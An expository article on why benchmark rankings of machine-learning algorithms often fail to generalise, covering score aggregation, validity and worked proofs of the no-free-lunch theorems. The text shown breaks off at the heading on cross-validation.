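# Why benchmark comparisons of learning algorithms often fail to generalise, and what the no-free-lunch theorems add

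## What a benchmark comparison is and what it is taken to show

Machine learning is the part of computer science that deals with programs that work out rules from examples. The procedure such a program follows is called a learning algorithm, or learner. For example, a learner given a few thousand emails that people have marked as junk or not junk returns a rule for sorting new ones. Many learners exist, and theory rarely settles which one to use, so researchers compare them by experiment. In a benchmark comparison, they run the candidate learners on the same sets of examples and count the mistakes each one makes.

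Researchers usually conclude from a benchmark comparison that the winner is the better learner in general, not only on the examples tested. Other people then pick it for problems that nobody tested, where it sometimes loses. Statistics and the way researchers assemble their datasets explain much of this. The no-free-lunch theorems, a group of mathematical results, are also relevant. They show that, averaged evenly over every possible problem, no learner beats another on inputs outside its training data.

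*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern practice to DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the late 1980s DARPA needed to know whether the artificial intelligence projects it funded were making progress, so it released data for narrowly defined problems and scored the entries on data it had held back. Benchmarking began as an aid to funding decisions and is now the dominant way of evaluating machine learning. Sciences from meteorology to sociology have also adopted it.

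### Learners, datasets and suites

A learner is an algorithm that produces a model from examples. The model is called a classifier when the labels are categories. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference between learners and classifiers with two companies. One sells an instrument that identifies blood cells. It needs a single accurate classifier, and how that classifier was produced hardly matters. The other sells an email program that learns to filter junk from the messages a user marks as junk. It has to choose a learner, because the program will keep building new filters after the sale. Benchmark tests measure models, but people usually use the results to draw conclusions about learners. The same learner trained on different examples produces a different model, which may be worse.

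A dataset is a collection of labelled examples for one prediction problem. Researchers split it into a training part, which they use to fit the model, and a test part, which they hold back to score the fitted model. Without the split, a learning algorithm could score perfectly by memorising the labels. The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of test examples that the model labels correctly. When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, in which they divide the dataset into, for example, ten pieces, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every piece.

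A benchmark suite is a fixed set of datasets or tasks with rules for scoring. *OpenML Benchmarking Suites* (2017) describes the OpenML100, a suite of 100 datasets from a public online collection. It includes only classification problems with 500 to 100,000 examples and at most 5,000 input features. It excludes sparse data, such as text, and problems in which the rarest class is very small compared with the most common. *TabArena* (2025) is a later suite for tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. Its compilers searched 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarking studies for realistic prediction tasks that practitioners would want to solve, and kept 51.

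### From scores to a ranking

A suite yields a grid of scores, one for each learner on each dataset. To name a winner, someone has to boil the grid down to a ranking, an order from best to worst. Suppose learners A and B have these accuracies on four datasets:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Learner B | 88 | 78 | 68 | 70 | 76 |
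| A's lead | +2 | +2 | +2 | −10 | −1 |

A wins on three of the four datasets, but B has the higher mean score, 76 to 75. If the better learner on each dataset is ranked 1 and the other 2, A has the better average rank, 1.25 to 1.75. Without the fourth dataset, A's mean is 80 and B's is 78, so A leads on all three measures. The result therefore depends on how the researcher combines the scores and on whether the suite includes one particular dataset.

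*Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) calls the two approaches "aggregate-then-rank" and "rank-then-aggregate", and warns that they can produce different winners. The mean suits a user who cares about the total number of correct predictions and especially wants to avoid a ten-point failure, while counting wins suits a user who wants to know how often A is the right choice.

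Each has a known weakness. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, doubts that accuracies from unrelated problems should be averaged, and points out that a single extreme result can outweigh all the others, as dataset 4 does here. This is worse when the score is an error in each problem's own units, because datasets with large errors then outweigh those with small ones, as *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) notes. Ranks avoid this, but *CalArena* (2026) points out that they count a very narrow win as much as a very large one.

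The choice of method does not always matter. *ScoringBench* (2026) compares average ranks with a method that keeps the size of each win but puts all datasets on a common scale, and finds a correlation of about 0.97 between the results. *fev-bench* (2025) gives a short proof that average rank and average win rate (the share of rivals that a learner beats, averaged over datasets) always produce the same order. With M learners, the win rate equals 1 − (average rank − 1)/(M − 1). For A that is 1 − 0.25, or three wins in four. With three or more learners, counting the datasets on which a learner beats all the others can produce a different order from both. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) treats this count as a separate method alongside the mean, the median and the mean rank.

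Under rank-based methods, the order of two learners can also depend on which other learners are included. If we add three weak learners to the example, they might score below both A and B on the first three datasets but score 64, 65 and 66 on the fourth, between A's 60 and B's 70. A would then rank fifth on the fourth dataset, and its average rank would worsen to 2. B's would stay at 1.75, so B would take the lead even though neither A's nor B's scores had changed. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the same effect in the large multi-task benchmarks for language models, where adding weak models can reorder the leaders.

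A ranking for a whole suite also hides how the order changes from one dataset to another. In one of Demšar's examples, four versions of the decision-tree learner C4.5 ran on 14 datasets. The plain version had the worst average rank, 3.143, yet it came first on two datasets, one on breast cancer and one on irises.

It helps to have a number for how far two rankings agree. Kendall's tau is the usual one here. Take every pair of learners, and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders. Then

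tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Three learners make three pairs. The orders A-B-C and A-C-B agree on A against B and on A against C, but disagree on B against C, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. Tau can look low for short rankings because, with three learners, a single swap of neighbours lowers it from 1 to 1/3. With more learners, each such swap changes tau less. A tau of 0.8 means that two rankings without ties agree on 90% of pairs. Tau also treats all pairs alike, so B-A-C is as far from A-B-C as A-C-B is, although only B-A-C has a new winner.

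### Four steps from a score to a verdict

In a typical machine learning paper, as Demšar describes it, someone proposes a new learner or an improvement to an old one, picks some datasets, runs the competitors and looks for better scores. The hypothesis that the new method is an improvement usually stays implicit. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. A beat B on these test examples.
2. A would beat B on fresh examples of the same problems.
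3. A would beat B on other problems of the kind.
4. A is the better learner.

A's win over B on these examples is a record of what happened, but the comparison can still be flawed. The code may contain a bug, or the researchers may have spent a week adjusting A's settings and left B's at their defaults.

The move to fresh examples is ordinary statistical estimation and the best understood of the four. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that suffice for a given model: the test data played no part in building it, the test examples are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. A claim about learners needs more than these conditions. Dietterich lists four sources of chance variation: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, random choices inside the learner (many neural networks start from random settings) and wrong labels. Some popular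 statistical tests account for only some of these. McNemar's test, for instance, compares the number of test examples that only A got wrong with the number that only B got wrong. It uses one training set, so it cannot show whether another would have reversed the result.

Dietterich sorts the statistical questions of the field into nine, eight of which concern a single problem. The ninth is whether algorithm A will beat algorithm B on problems from new domains, given results from several others, and Dietterich calls it "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". For this question, each dataset counts as one observation, even if it has a million test examples that establish which algorithm does better on it. The sample size is therefore the number of datasets, which in Demšar's experience can be as small as five and is usually well below 30.

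Most of the research on whether comparisons generalise concerns this step. Statistical theory gives the limits of what a handful of datasets can establish, provided they are a fair sample, and audits of the standard collections check whether they are. Experiments that vary the choice of datasets measure how easily the winner changes, and comparisons across hundreds of datasets show how often the overall winner loses on individual datasets. The most direct test is whether a published ranking holds on datasets that were not used to produce it.

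The last step, to "A is the better learner", no longer specifies the problems on which A is better. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to this step because they concern what such a claim could mean if no problem is more likely than another. Research on which learners suit which kinds of problem is also relevant, since if it succeeded, "better" could be replaced with "better for problems like these".

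All four steps concern how algorithms rank, and predicting a ranking is less ambitious than predicting scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Existing models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking held.

### Validity and the target population

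Evaluation research calls the two halves of this chain internal and external validity. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a survey of evaluation failures, brought the terms to machine learning. A comparison is internally valid if it was sound on its own terms, with fair opponents, correct code and a clean test set. It is externally valid if its result holds on other problems. Even a flawless experiment on four datasets can have a result that holds only on those four. In *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022) observe that the field has paid more attention to internal validity, for example by pressing researchers to report statistical uncertainty, while claims that reach beyond the tested datasets often escape scrutiny.

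In *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, Matteucci and Neumann (2026) define external validity as the probability that two runs of a study, each with the same number of freshly drawn datasets, give results that differ by less than some tolerance. What counts as a difference depends on the research question. One reader may only care whether algorithm A keeps its rank, another whether the top three algorithms are the same, and a third whether the entire order holds. The same study can have high external validity for one of these questions and low external validity for another.

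But drawing fresh datasets requires knowing the target population, which is all the problems the comparison is meant to cover. It might be every medical dataset with under a thousand patients, or every spreadsheet-like problem that a bank encounters in a year. Papers often leave the target population unstated, and then the suite's selection rules determine it by default. A ranking on the OpenML100 is little evidence of how algorithms perform on text, because the suite's compilers left text out.

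Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, works out what such exclusions can do. If a share W of the test cases is missing, then for any score that averages over cases

A's lead on everything = (1 − W) × A's lead on the kept part + W × A's lead on the missing part.

If dataset 4 in the earlier example is the missing part, W is a quarter. A leads by 2 points on the other three datasets and trails by 10 on dataset 4, so its overall lead is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 10 = −1, which means B wins by one point. Anyone who saw only the first three datasets would know about A's 2-point lead but could not know that it trails by 10 on the fourth.

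Li audited ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they were meant to cover. It is harder to tell how often such exclusions change which model wins, because that requires recovering the missing units and testing on them. Li did this for WN18RR, a benchmark for predicting links between word meanings, which includes 41,105 of the 112,199 meanings it was meant to cover. When Li added the missing meanings to the candidate answers, one of 15 pairs of models changed order. That reversal disappeared under a second scoring method, and also when Li reweighted the missing meanings to resemble the kept ones in how many links they had in the training data. The effect is small, but it comes from a single benchmark and from models compared on one task. There is more room for rankings to change when learners are compared across unrelated problems.

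The broader a claim is, the less support any benchmark suite can give it. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to treating ImageNet as a measure of progress in seeing, or a set of English-language tasks as a measure of understanding language, because the tasks in such benchmarks seem to them to have been chosen more for convenience than systematically. The claim "A is the better learner" is broader still. Someone who makes it probably means that A is better on the problems people actually use learning algorithms for, but nobody has a list of those problems. Taken literally, the claim covers every possible problem, and whether A is better across all of them can be worked out by counting.

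## The no-free-lunch theorems, proved by counting

Suppose a problem has a finite number of possible inputs, each with one of two labels. Then there are only finitely many ways to label the inputs, and a researcher with unlimited time could test two learners on all of them. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all these labellings, the two learners would always be equally accurate on inputs outside the training data.

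The best-known versions of the theorems for learning from labelled examples are in Schaffer (1994), *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, and Wolpert (1996), *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Schaffer built on an early form that Wolpert had published in 1992. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the theorems as a formal elaboration of doubts about generalising from experience that go back at least to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume.

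### Three breakfasts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the idea with oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it turned out on earlier days. Three days allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 histories. A learner is a rule that gives a prediction for each of seven possible records: the empty record on day one, T or N on day two, and TT, TN, NT or NN on day three. There are therefore 2⁷ = 128 possible learners. The table shows the errors of three of them. Two of the three need a separate prediction for the first day, and both predict T.

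| History | Always predict T | Repeat yesterday | Predict the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and so would the columns of the other 125 learners. This is because each pattern of right and wrong predictions comes from exactly one of the eight histories. For the pattern right, wrong, right, the first outcome must match the learner's first prediction, which is the same in every history. That outcome determines the second prediction, which the second outcome must contradict. The first two outcomes determine the third prediction, which the third outcome must match. The same reasoning applies to the other seven patterns. Of the eight patterns, one has no errors, three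 have one, three have two and one has three. The average is 12/8 = 1.5 errors in three predictions, the same as for guessing with a coin.

Two learners with the same average error can win different numbers of histories. Repeating yesterday beats always predicting T in two histories, TNN and NNN, and loses in three, TNT, NTT and NTN. The totals still balance because it wins NNN by two errors, while the other win and the three losses are by one. Wolpert's statement that "as many" problems favour one learner as favour the other therefore holds only if larger wins count for more. The theorem also allows a lopsided relation between two learners, which Wolpert calls a "head-to-head" distinction. Here, repeating yesterday beats always predicting T by two errors in one history and never loses to it by two.

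### Eight kinds of bowl, six of them tasted

In an ordinary classification problem, the learner predicts from features of each input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe each bowl by its temperature, colour and smell. Each feature has two possible values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. A target function, the true rule linking inputs to labels, assigns T or N to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions.

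Suppose the training data cover six of the eight kinds, and all six are labelled N. Only four target functions agree with these data, one for each way of labelling the last two kinds. The table shows how two classifiers do on these four functions.

| True labels of the two unseen kinds | Error if the classifier predicts N, T | Error if the classifier predicts N, N |
|---|---|---|
| N, N | 1/2 | 0 |
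| N, T | 0 | 1/2 |
| T, N | 1 | 1/2 |
| T, T | 1/2 | 1 |

Whichever labels a classifier predicts for the two unseen kinds, its error on them is 0 in one case, 1/2 in two cases and 1 in one case, which averages to 1/2. A classifier that predicts N, N continues the pattern in the training data, but its average error is the same as any other classifier's. The same argument works for any labels on the six kinds in the training data. There are 64 ways to label those six kinds, and each is consistent with four target functions, which gives all 64 × 4 = 256 target functions. A learner's average error is 1/2 within each group of four, so it is 1/2 over all 256.

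### The general theorem

Let a problem have N possible inputs and two labels. Let T now stand for the set of inputs in the training data, and suppose that it leaves out at least one input. For a target function f, the learner A receives the inputs in T with the labels that f gives them, and returns a classifier. Its off-training-set error, err(A, f, T), is the share of inputs outside T that the classifier labels wrongly. Then for every learner A and every T,

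(1/2ᴺ) × Σ err(A, f, T) = 1/2,

where the sum runs over all 2ᴺ target functions.

The proof takes one unseen input at a time. For any input x outside T, the target functions form pairs that agree everywhere except at x. Both members of a pair give the learner the same training data, so the learner returns the same classifier and makes the same prediction for x. That prediction is right for one member of the pair and wrong for the other, so it is wrong for exactly half of all target functions. The same holds for every other input outside T, so the average share of wrong predictions on these inputs is 1/2.

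This argument does not depend on how the learner works. If the learner makes random choices, the argument applies to each outcome of those choices. Since the equation holds for every T, it also holds on average, however the researcher draws the training inputs. With K labels instead of two, the pairs become groups of K. Each prediction is wrong for K − 1 members of its group, so the average error is 1 − 1/K.

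The labels can also be noisy, so that two bowls of the same kind may have different labels. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account of this version, each input has its own probability of being labelled T. The average is taken over all possible values of these probabilities, with every value from 0 to 1 weighted equally and each input's probability independent of the others. Training data then give no information about an unseen input. Its probability of being T averages 1/2, so either prediction has an expected error of 1/2.

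It follows that, off the training set, no learner does at least as well as another on every target function and better on some. If A has a lower error than B on one target function, B must have a lower error than A on another, because their totals are equal. Schaffer presents this as a conservation law, in which better-than-random performance in some situations comes with an equal amount of worse-than-random performance in others. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995) accepts the law but objects that it adds up performance without regard to how likely each target function is.

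### Why the theorem uses off-training-set error

The equality fails if the training inputs count towards the score. Return to the eight kinds of bowl with six in the training data, and compare three learners:

- A learner that memorises the training labels and guesses the rest makes no errors on the six and one error on average on the other two. Its average error over all eight is 1/8.
- A learner that always predicts T has an average error of 1/2.
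- A learner that reverses every training label and guesses the rest has an average error of 7/8.

These large differences reflect only how well each learner reproduces its training labels. Off-training-set error counts only the predictions for new inputs.

Learning theory, which proves mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms, normally measures error over all inputs. It assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source, so a test input may repeat a training input. Wolpert considers off-training-set error the more natural measure of generalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less sure when labels are noisy, because a learner then still has something to estimate about inputs it has already seen.

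The two measures are often almost identical. If there are n training examples and the inputs consist of m binary features, with all combinations equally likely, the expected values differ by at most n/2ᵐ. For a million examples with 40 features, that is less than one in a million. If the inputs vary continuously, the chance of drawing the same input twice is zero, so the two measures are equal.

This near-equality creates an apparent contradiction, because learning theory does prove that some learners do well compared with others, with no assumption about the target function. A standard example is empirical risk minimisation. The user supplies a list of candidate classifiers, and the learner returns the one with the fewest errors on the training data. Its expected error over all inputs exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

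√(ln C / 2n),

where C is the number of candidates and n the number of training examples. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.019. A perverse learner that returns the candidate with the most training errors comes equally close to the worst candidate on the list. One learner therefore finds nearly the best classifier available and the other nearly the worst, yet by the theorem both have an average off-training-set error of 1/2.

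Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve this by looking at the list of candidates. If the learner's expected error is close to both 1/2 and the best candidate's expected error, then the best candidate's expected error must also be close to 1/2. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the best candidate's error averaged over all target functions is at least about 0.48 and the worst candidate's is at most about 0.52, as long as the two error measures nearly coincide. The guarantee covers how well the learner chooses from the list, but not whether the list contains anything useful. A typical target function has labels scattered at random, and no list of that size contains a useful candidate for it.

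The same reasoning limits what a proof that makes no assumptions could show. In the case with 40 features, no learner can beat another by more than about two errors in a million on every target function, even when inputs seen in training count towards the error. A larger margin on every function would mean a larger margin on average, which the theorem rules out.

Wolpert has a further objection to treating learning-theory results as reasons to prefer one learner. These results hold the target function fixed and average over the training sets it might have produced, whereas someone with a real problem has one training set and does not know the target function. Applying the results to that training set requires an assumption about which target functions are likely, and Wolpert argues that this remains true however many unseen inputs there are. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not deny that such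 an assumption is needed, but they place it in the choice of candidate classifiers. A user with good reason to believe that one of the candidates is accurate also has good reason to use a learner that will find it.

### A version without averages

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a no-free-lunch theorem that does not average over problems in its statement. Take any learner for problems with two labels, and any number of training examples m that is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a problem for which a perfect classifier exists, but on which the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of returning a classifier with an error of 1/8 or more. The proof uses the pairing argument again:

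1. Choose 2m inputs, and consider only problems in which these inputs occur, all equally often. There are 2²ᵐ ways to label them.
2. The m training examples cover at most m of these inputs, so at least half remain unseen. Over all labellings, the learner's error on the unseen inputs averages 1/2. Its error on all 2m inputs therefore averages at least 1/4.
3. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average. On that labelling, the learner's expected error is at least 1/4.
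4. An error rate cannot exceed 1. If the learner's error reaches 1/8 with probability p, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this to be at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

Another learner can solve the same problem. A trivial example is a learner that ignores its data and always returns the correct labelling. A less artificial learner chooses from a short list of candidate labellings that happens to include the correct one. Given enough examples, it will usually choose the correct labelling or one nearly as good.

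The expected error is 1/4 because the learner may see up to half of the inputs. If there are at least k times as many possible inputs as training examples, the figure rises to 1/2 − 1/(2k). This is 0.45 for k = 10 and 0.495 for k = 100, so on its worst problem the learner does hardly better than random guessing. These figures measure error over all inputs, so the result does not depend on Wolpert's choice of measure.

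The theorem rules out a universal learner, one that succeeds on every problem that some learner can solve, but some learners could still be better than others across the board. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point to results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s with computable rules. For every such rule, another succeeds on all the same sequences and on further ones as well, so no rule is best, even though many are clearly worse than others.

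### Averaging over problem distributions

People meet some problems more often than others. A problem distribution describes this by giving each target function f a probability P(f). The expected error of a learner is then

Σ P(f) × err(A, f, T),

again summed over all target functions, if the choice of training inputs does not depend on f. The errors depend only on the learner and the probabilities only on the world. A learner does well when its low errors fall on target functions with high probabilities, and Wolpert calls such a learner "aligned" with the distribution.

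Wolpert also gives a version of the theorem that averages over distributions, in response to the objection that the real distribution is surely not uniform. The simplest case has one unseen bowl. Learner A predicts T for it and learner B predicts N. If the bowl is T with probability p, then A's expected error is 1 − p and B's is p. At p = 0.9, A's error is 0.1 and B's is 0.9. At p = 0.1, the errors are swapped. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, both learners have an error of 1/2.

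The general proof averages all possible problem distributions with equal weight. By symmetry, every target function has the same probability in this average, so it is the uniform distribution over target functions, under which all learners have the same average performance. If learner A outperforms learner B under some distributions, B must therefore outperform A under others.

Wolpert therefore concludes that non-uniformity alone is no reason to prefer a particular learner. In the example, knowing that p is not 1/2 doesn't help one choose between A and B without also knowing whether p is higher or lower. Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and does not claim that the real one is uniform. But this version still gives every distribution equal weight, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to it as critics object to giving every target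 function equal weight.

### Conditions and free lunches

The pairing argument works because it counts every wrong prediction equally. More generally, the theorem requires a scoring rule that gives every prediction the same total penalty, summed over all possible true labels. Many scoring rules do not meet this condition. Suppose that the penalty is 10 points for missing an illness and 1 point for a false alarm. Averaged over all target functions, the penalty is 0.5 points for predicting "ill" and 5 points for predicting "healthy". A learner that always predicts "ill" then beats one that always predicts "healthy", with no assumption about which patients are ill beyond the uniform average.

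When learners predict probabilities, whether they all have the same average penalty can depend on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for T, 0 for N), every learner still averages 1/2, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note. If the penalty is the square of that distance, a learner that always states 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 each time, while one that always states 0% or 100% averages 0.5.

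Advantages of this kind are known as free lunches. Wolpert's companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), examines how learners differ before anyone makes assumptions about the target function. The free lunches in the two examples don't come from learning, though. Under a uniform average, the training data carry no information about unseen labels, so the best strategy in both cases is to ignore the data and always give the same cautious answer.

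The theorem also needs a finite set of labels and a finite or countable set of inputs. Without these limits, "all target functions, equally weighted" may have no clear meaning. The restriction matters little in practice, because a digital computer stores every input in a limited number of bits. Even so, thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion possible inputs, and the number of target functions, or ways to label those inputs, has more than 300 million digits.

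The tie holds under a uniform average, but also under some other distributions. For a given set of training inputs, the proof needs only that each unseen label is equally likely to be T or N, whatever the training labels are. If the training labels make one answer more likely for some unseen input, a learner that exploits this can do better than a coin toss.

"Learner" here means any rule for getting from data to a classifier. If a researcher tries ten methods by cross-validation and keeps the best, that whole procedure is one learner, and the theorem gives it no advantage over the procedure that keeps the worst. The theorem does not cover people who also use information from outside the data, such as what a doctor knows about a disease.

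### The search version

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove a similar result for search algorithms, which look for a function's lowest value by evaluating it at one point after another. Each choice of point can depend on the values found so far. If the sets of points and values are finite, all search algorithms that never revisit a point perform equally on average over all functions. Later work showed that all algorithms also perform equally on a smaller set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, according to an abstract by Igel and Toussaint reproduced on Martin Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems*. A set is closed under permutation if rearranging any function's values among the points gives a function in the set. Igel and Toussaint showed that only a negligible share of all possible sets have this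 property.

Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, checked a case small enough to enumerate. Four points with values 0 or 1 give 16 functions, and the points can be visited in 24 fixed orders. Every order needs 30 evaluations in total to find a 0 in each function, counting four for the function that has none. Four of the 16 functions have exactly one 0, and on these alone every order needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 evaluations. Removing a single function can make the totals differ. Without the function whose 0 is at point 4, the order 1-2-3-4 needs six evaluations and the order 4-1-2-3 needs nine. Sroka also built new test sets by adding and subtracting the original functions, and found that some orders did better than others on them. Sroka calls these differences local violations of the theorem, but also notes that the new sets are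 no longer closed under permutation, so the theorem never applied to them.

### Inductive bias

After six bowls that were all N, four labellings of the remaining two kinds fit the data equally well. A learner that returns a classifier has to choose one of them, and whatever determines its choice, since the data cannot, is called its inductive bias, a term that does not imply a fault. Sewell's *No Free Lunch Theorems* credits the computer scientist Tom Mitchell with showing in 1980 that learning without any bias is futile, before Schaffer and Wolpert showed it more rigorously. A bias lowers the total error on target functions that match it and, by the theorem, raises the total error on the rest by the same amount.

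Some biases are easy to state. The nearest-neighbour method gives a new input the label of the most similar training example, so it does well when similar inputs tend to share a label. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of predicting whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and hardness. A learner might consider only rules that mark out a rectangle, so that a papaya counts as tasty if its colour and hardness each fall within a certain range. This bias is a guess based on experience with other fruit.

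They also describe the trade-off in restricting a learner this way. The error of a learner that picks from a list of candidates is the error of the best candidate, which is high if the bias is wrong for the problem, plus the extra error from failing to identify that candidate with limited data. This extra error tends to grow with the list, and the bound given earlier shows how fast. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.019 for a thousand candidates and only 0.026 for a million. But if the list contains every possible rule for inputs with 30 yes-or-no features, the bound is about 193, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A learner with that list has ruled out nothing in advance, and it has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing on unseen inputs.

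In some methods the user supplies the bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that empirical risk minimisation takes a list of candidate rules as well as data, so the same method can have a different bias in every application. Neural networks are harder to describe this way because they usually have enough parameters to represent almost any rule, so the list of candidates restricts very little. The usual training method still tends to find solutions that are simple in certain respects, such as ones whose predictions barely change when the parameters change slightly. Much of the bias therefore comes from how the network and its training method interact, and researchers have to rely largely on experiments to learn which problems suit the network.

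## What the theorems imply about benchmark comparisons

The no-free-lunch theorems average over every possible problem, while a benchmark suite contains only a few. Relating the two requires knowing how a learner's performance depends on the problems it is given, which Wolpert's inner-product formula describes.

### The inner-product formula

The formula in the previous section weighted each target function by its probability before any data had come in. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, gives a version for someone who already has training data d:

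expected error = Σ P(h | d) × P(f | d) × C(f, h, d),

where the sum runs over all target functions f and all classifiers h.

- P(h | d) describes the learner. It is the probability that the learner returns the classifier h when it receives the data d. If the learner makes no random choices, this is 1 for a single classifier and 0 for all others.
- P(f | d) describes the world. It is the probability that f is the true rule, given the data. If the labels contain no noise, any target function that contradicts the data has probability 0.
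- C(f, h, d) is the cost of returning h when the truth is f. Here it is the share of unseen inputs that h labels wrongly.

Take the six bowls of oatmeal that were all N, which left four ways to label the last two kinds: NN, NT, TN and TT. Suppose that these have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, as they might in a world where bowls tend to be alike. A learner that predicts N for both kinds has errors of 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1 in the four cases, so its expected error is

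0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2.

A learner that predicts T for both has the same four errors in reverse order, and its expected error is 0.8. If the four probabilities were equal, both learners would have an expected error of 1/2.

This operation is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. Wolpert and Macready picture the lists as arrows, one for the algorithm and one for the problem distribution. The algorithm's performance depends on how closely the two arrows line up. All algorithms line up equally well with the uniform distribution and differ only in how well they line up with other distributions.

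A learner's lead in a benchmark has the same form. If err(A, f) is A's expected error on problem f, then A's mean lead over B is

Σ w(f) × [err(B, f) − err(A, f)],

where w gives each of the n tested problems a weight of 1/n and every other problem a weight of 0. A's lead on the target population is the same sum with P(f), the probability of meeting each problem, in place of w(f). Anyone who generalises from a benchmark is therefore replacing one set of weights with another and hoping that the sum keeps its sign.

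Researchers know w but almost never know P. Wolpert and Macready's example is the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Years of research have produced algorithms that match the versions of the problem that interest researchers, but the distribution of those versions is hard to write down.

Wolpert and Macready argue that an algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on the rest. They conclude that readers of results from a few sample problems "should be very wary of trying to generalize those results to other problems".

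The theorem is a weak reason for this warning, though the warning may be sound. Suppose that A's error on unseen bowls is 0.5 lower than B's on five of the 256 target functions for the eight kinds of bowl. B's error must then be lower than A's by a total of 2.5 across the other 251, or about 0.01 on average. With thirty features instead of three, there are so many target functions that this average difference is practically zero. If a new problem were picked uniformly at random from all the possible ones, A and B would have almost the same expected error, whatever had happened on the first five, so the theorem gives no reason to expect A to start losing to B.

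### Two professors

The theorem also applies to learning from experience which algorithms suit the real world, because this is itself a learning problem. Wolpert considers the case of running the algorithms on many real problems and using the record of winners to predict which will win next.

In Wolpert's example, two professors, Smith and Jones, each produce an algorithm for any search problem they are given. Each problem can be treated as an input, labelled by whether Smith's algorithm did better, so a list of past contests is a training set. One rule for learning from it is to predict that whoever won most of the past contests will keep winning. Another is to predict that the loser will start to win. By the theorem, these two rules do equally well on average over all possible ways of labelling the problems, even if Jones always submits random search. If each professor always submits one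 fixed algorithm, the example becomes an ordinary comparison of two algorithms. The argument doesn't depend on their being search algorithms, so it also applies to learners.

Suppose there are eight datasets in all, and researchers have tested A and B on five of them. A won all five. If ties are impossible, there are eight ways to fill in the other three:

AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB, BAA, BAB, BBA, BBB.

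A wins the sixth dataset in four of the eight possibilities, and the same is true of the seventh and eighth datasets. Averaged over all eight possibilities, predicting three more wins for A produces 1.5 errors, and so does predicting three wins for B. If the possibilities are equally likely, A's perfect record does not help predict the next result.

It is sometimes correct to predict that the algorithm that lost the published comparisons will win the next one. Suppose A's developers tried all eight datasets and published only the five that A won, so B won the other three. More generally, past wins predict future wins only if the tested and untested datasets are related in a suitable way, and we cannot tell from the list of past wins whether they are.

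This second application of the theorem does not follow from the first, because it averages over the ways to assign winners to problems rather than the ways to label inputs within a problem. The two averages can give different results. Over the eight oatmeal histories, always predicting T beats repeating yesterday three times, loses twice and ties three times. If every history is equally likely, always predicting T therefore wins 3/5 of the contests that have a winner, whereas an even average over patterns of winners would give 1/2.

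For the same reason, evidence against one average need not count against the other. Real problems could contain many regularities that learners exploit, while those favouring A and those favouring B appear across datasets in no discernible order. Learners could then predict labels within each dataset even though nobody could predict whether A or B would do better on the next one.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

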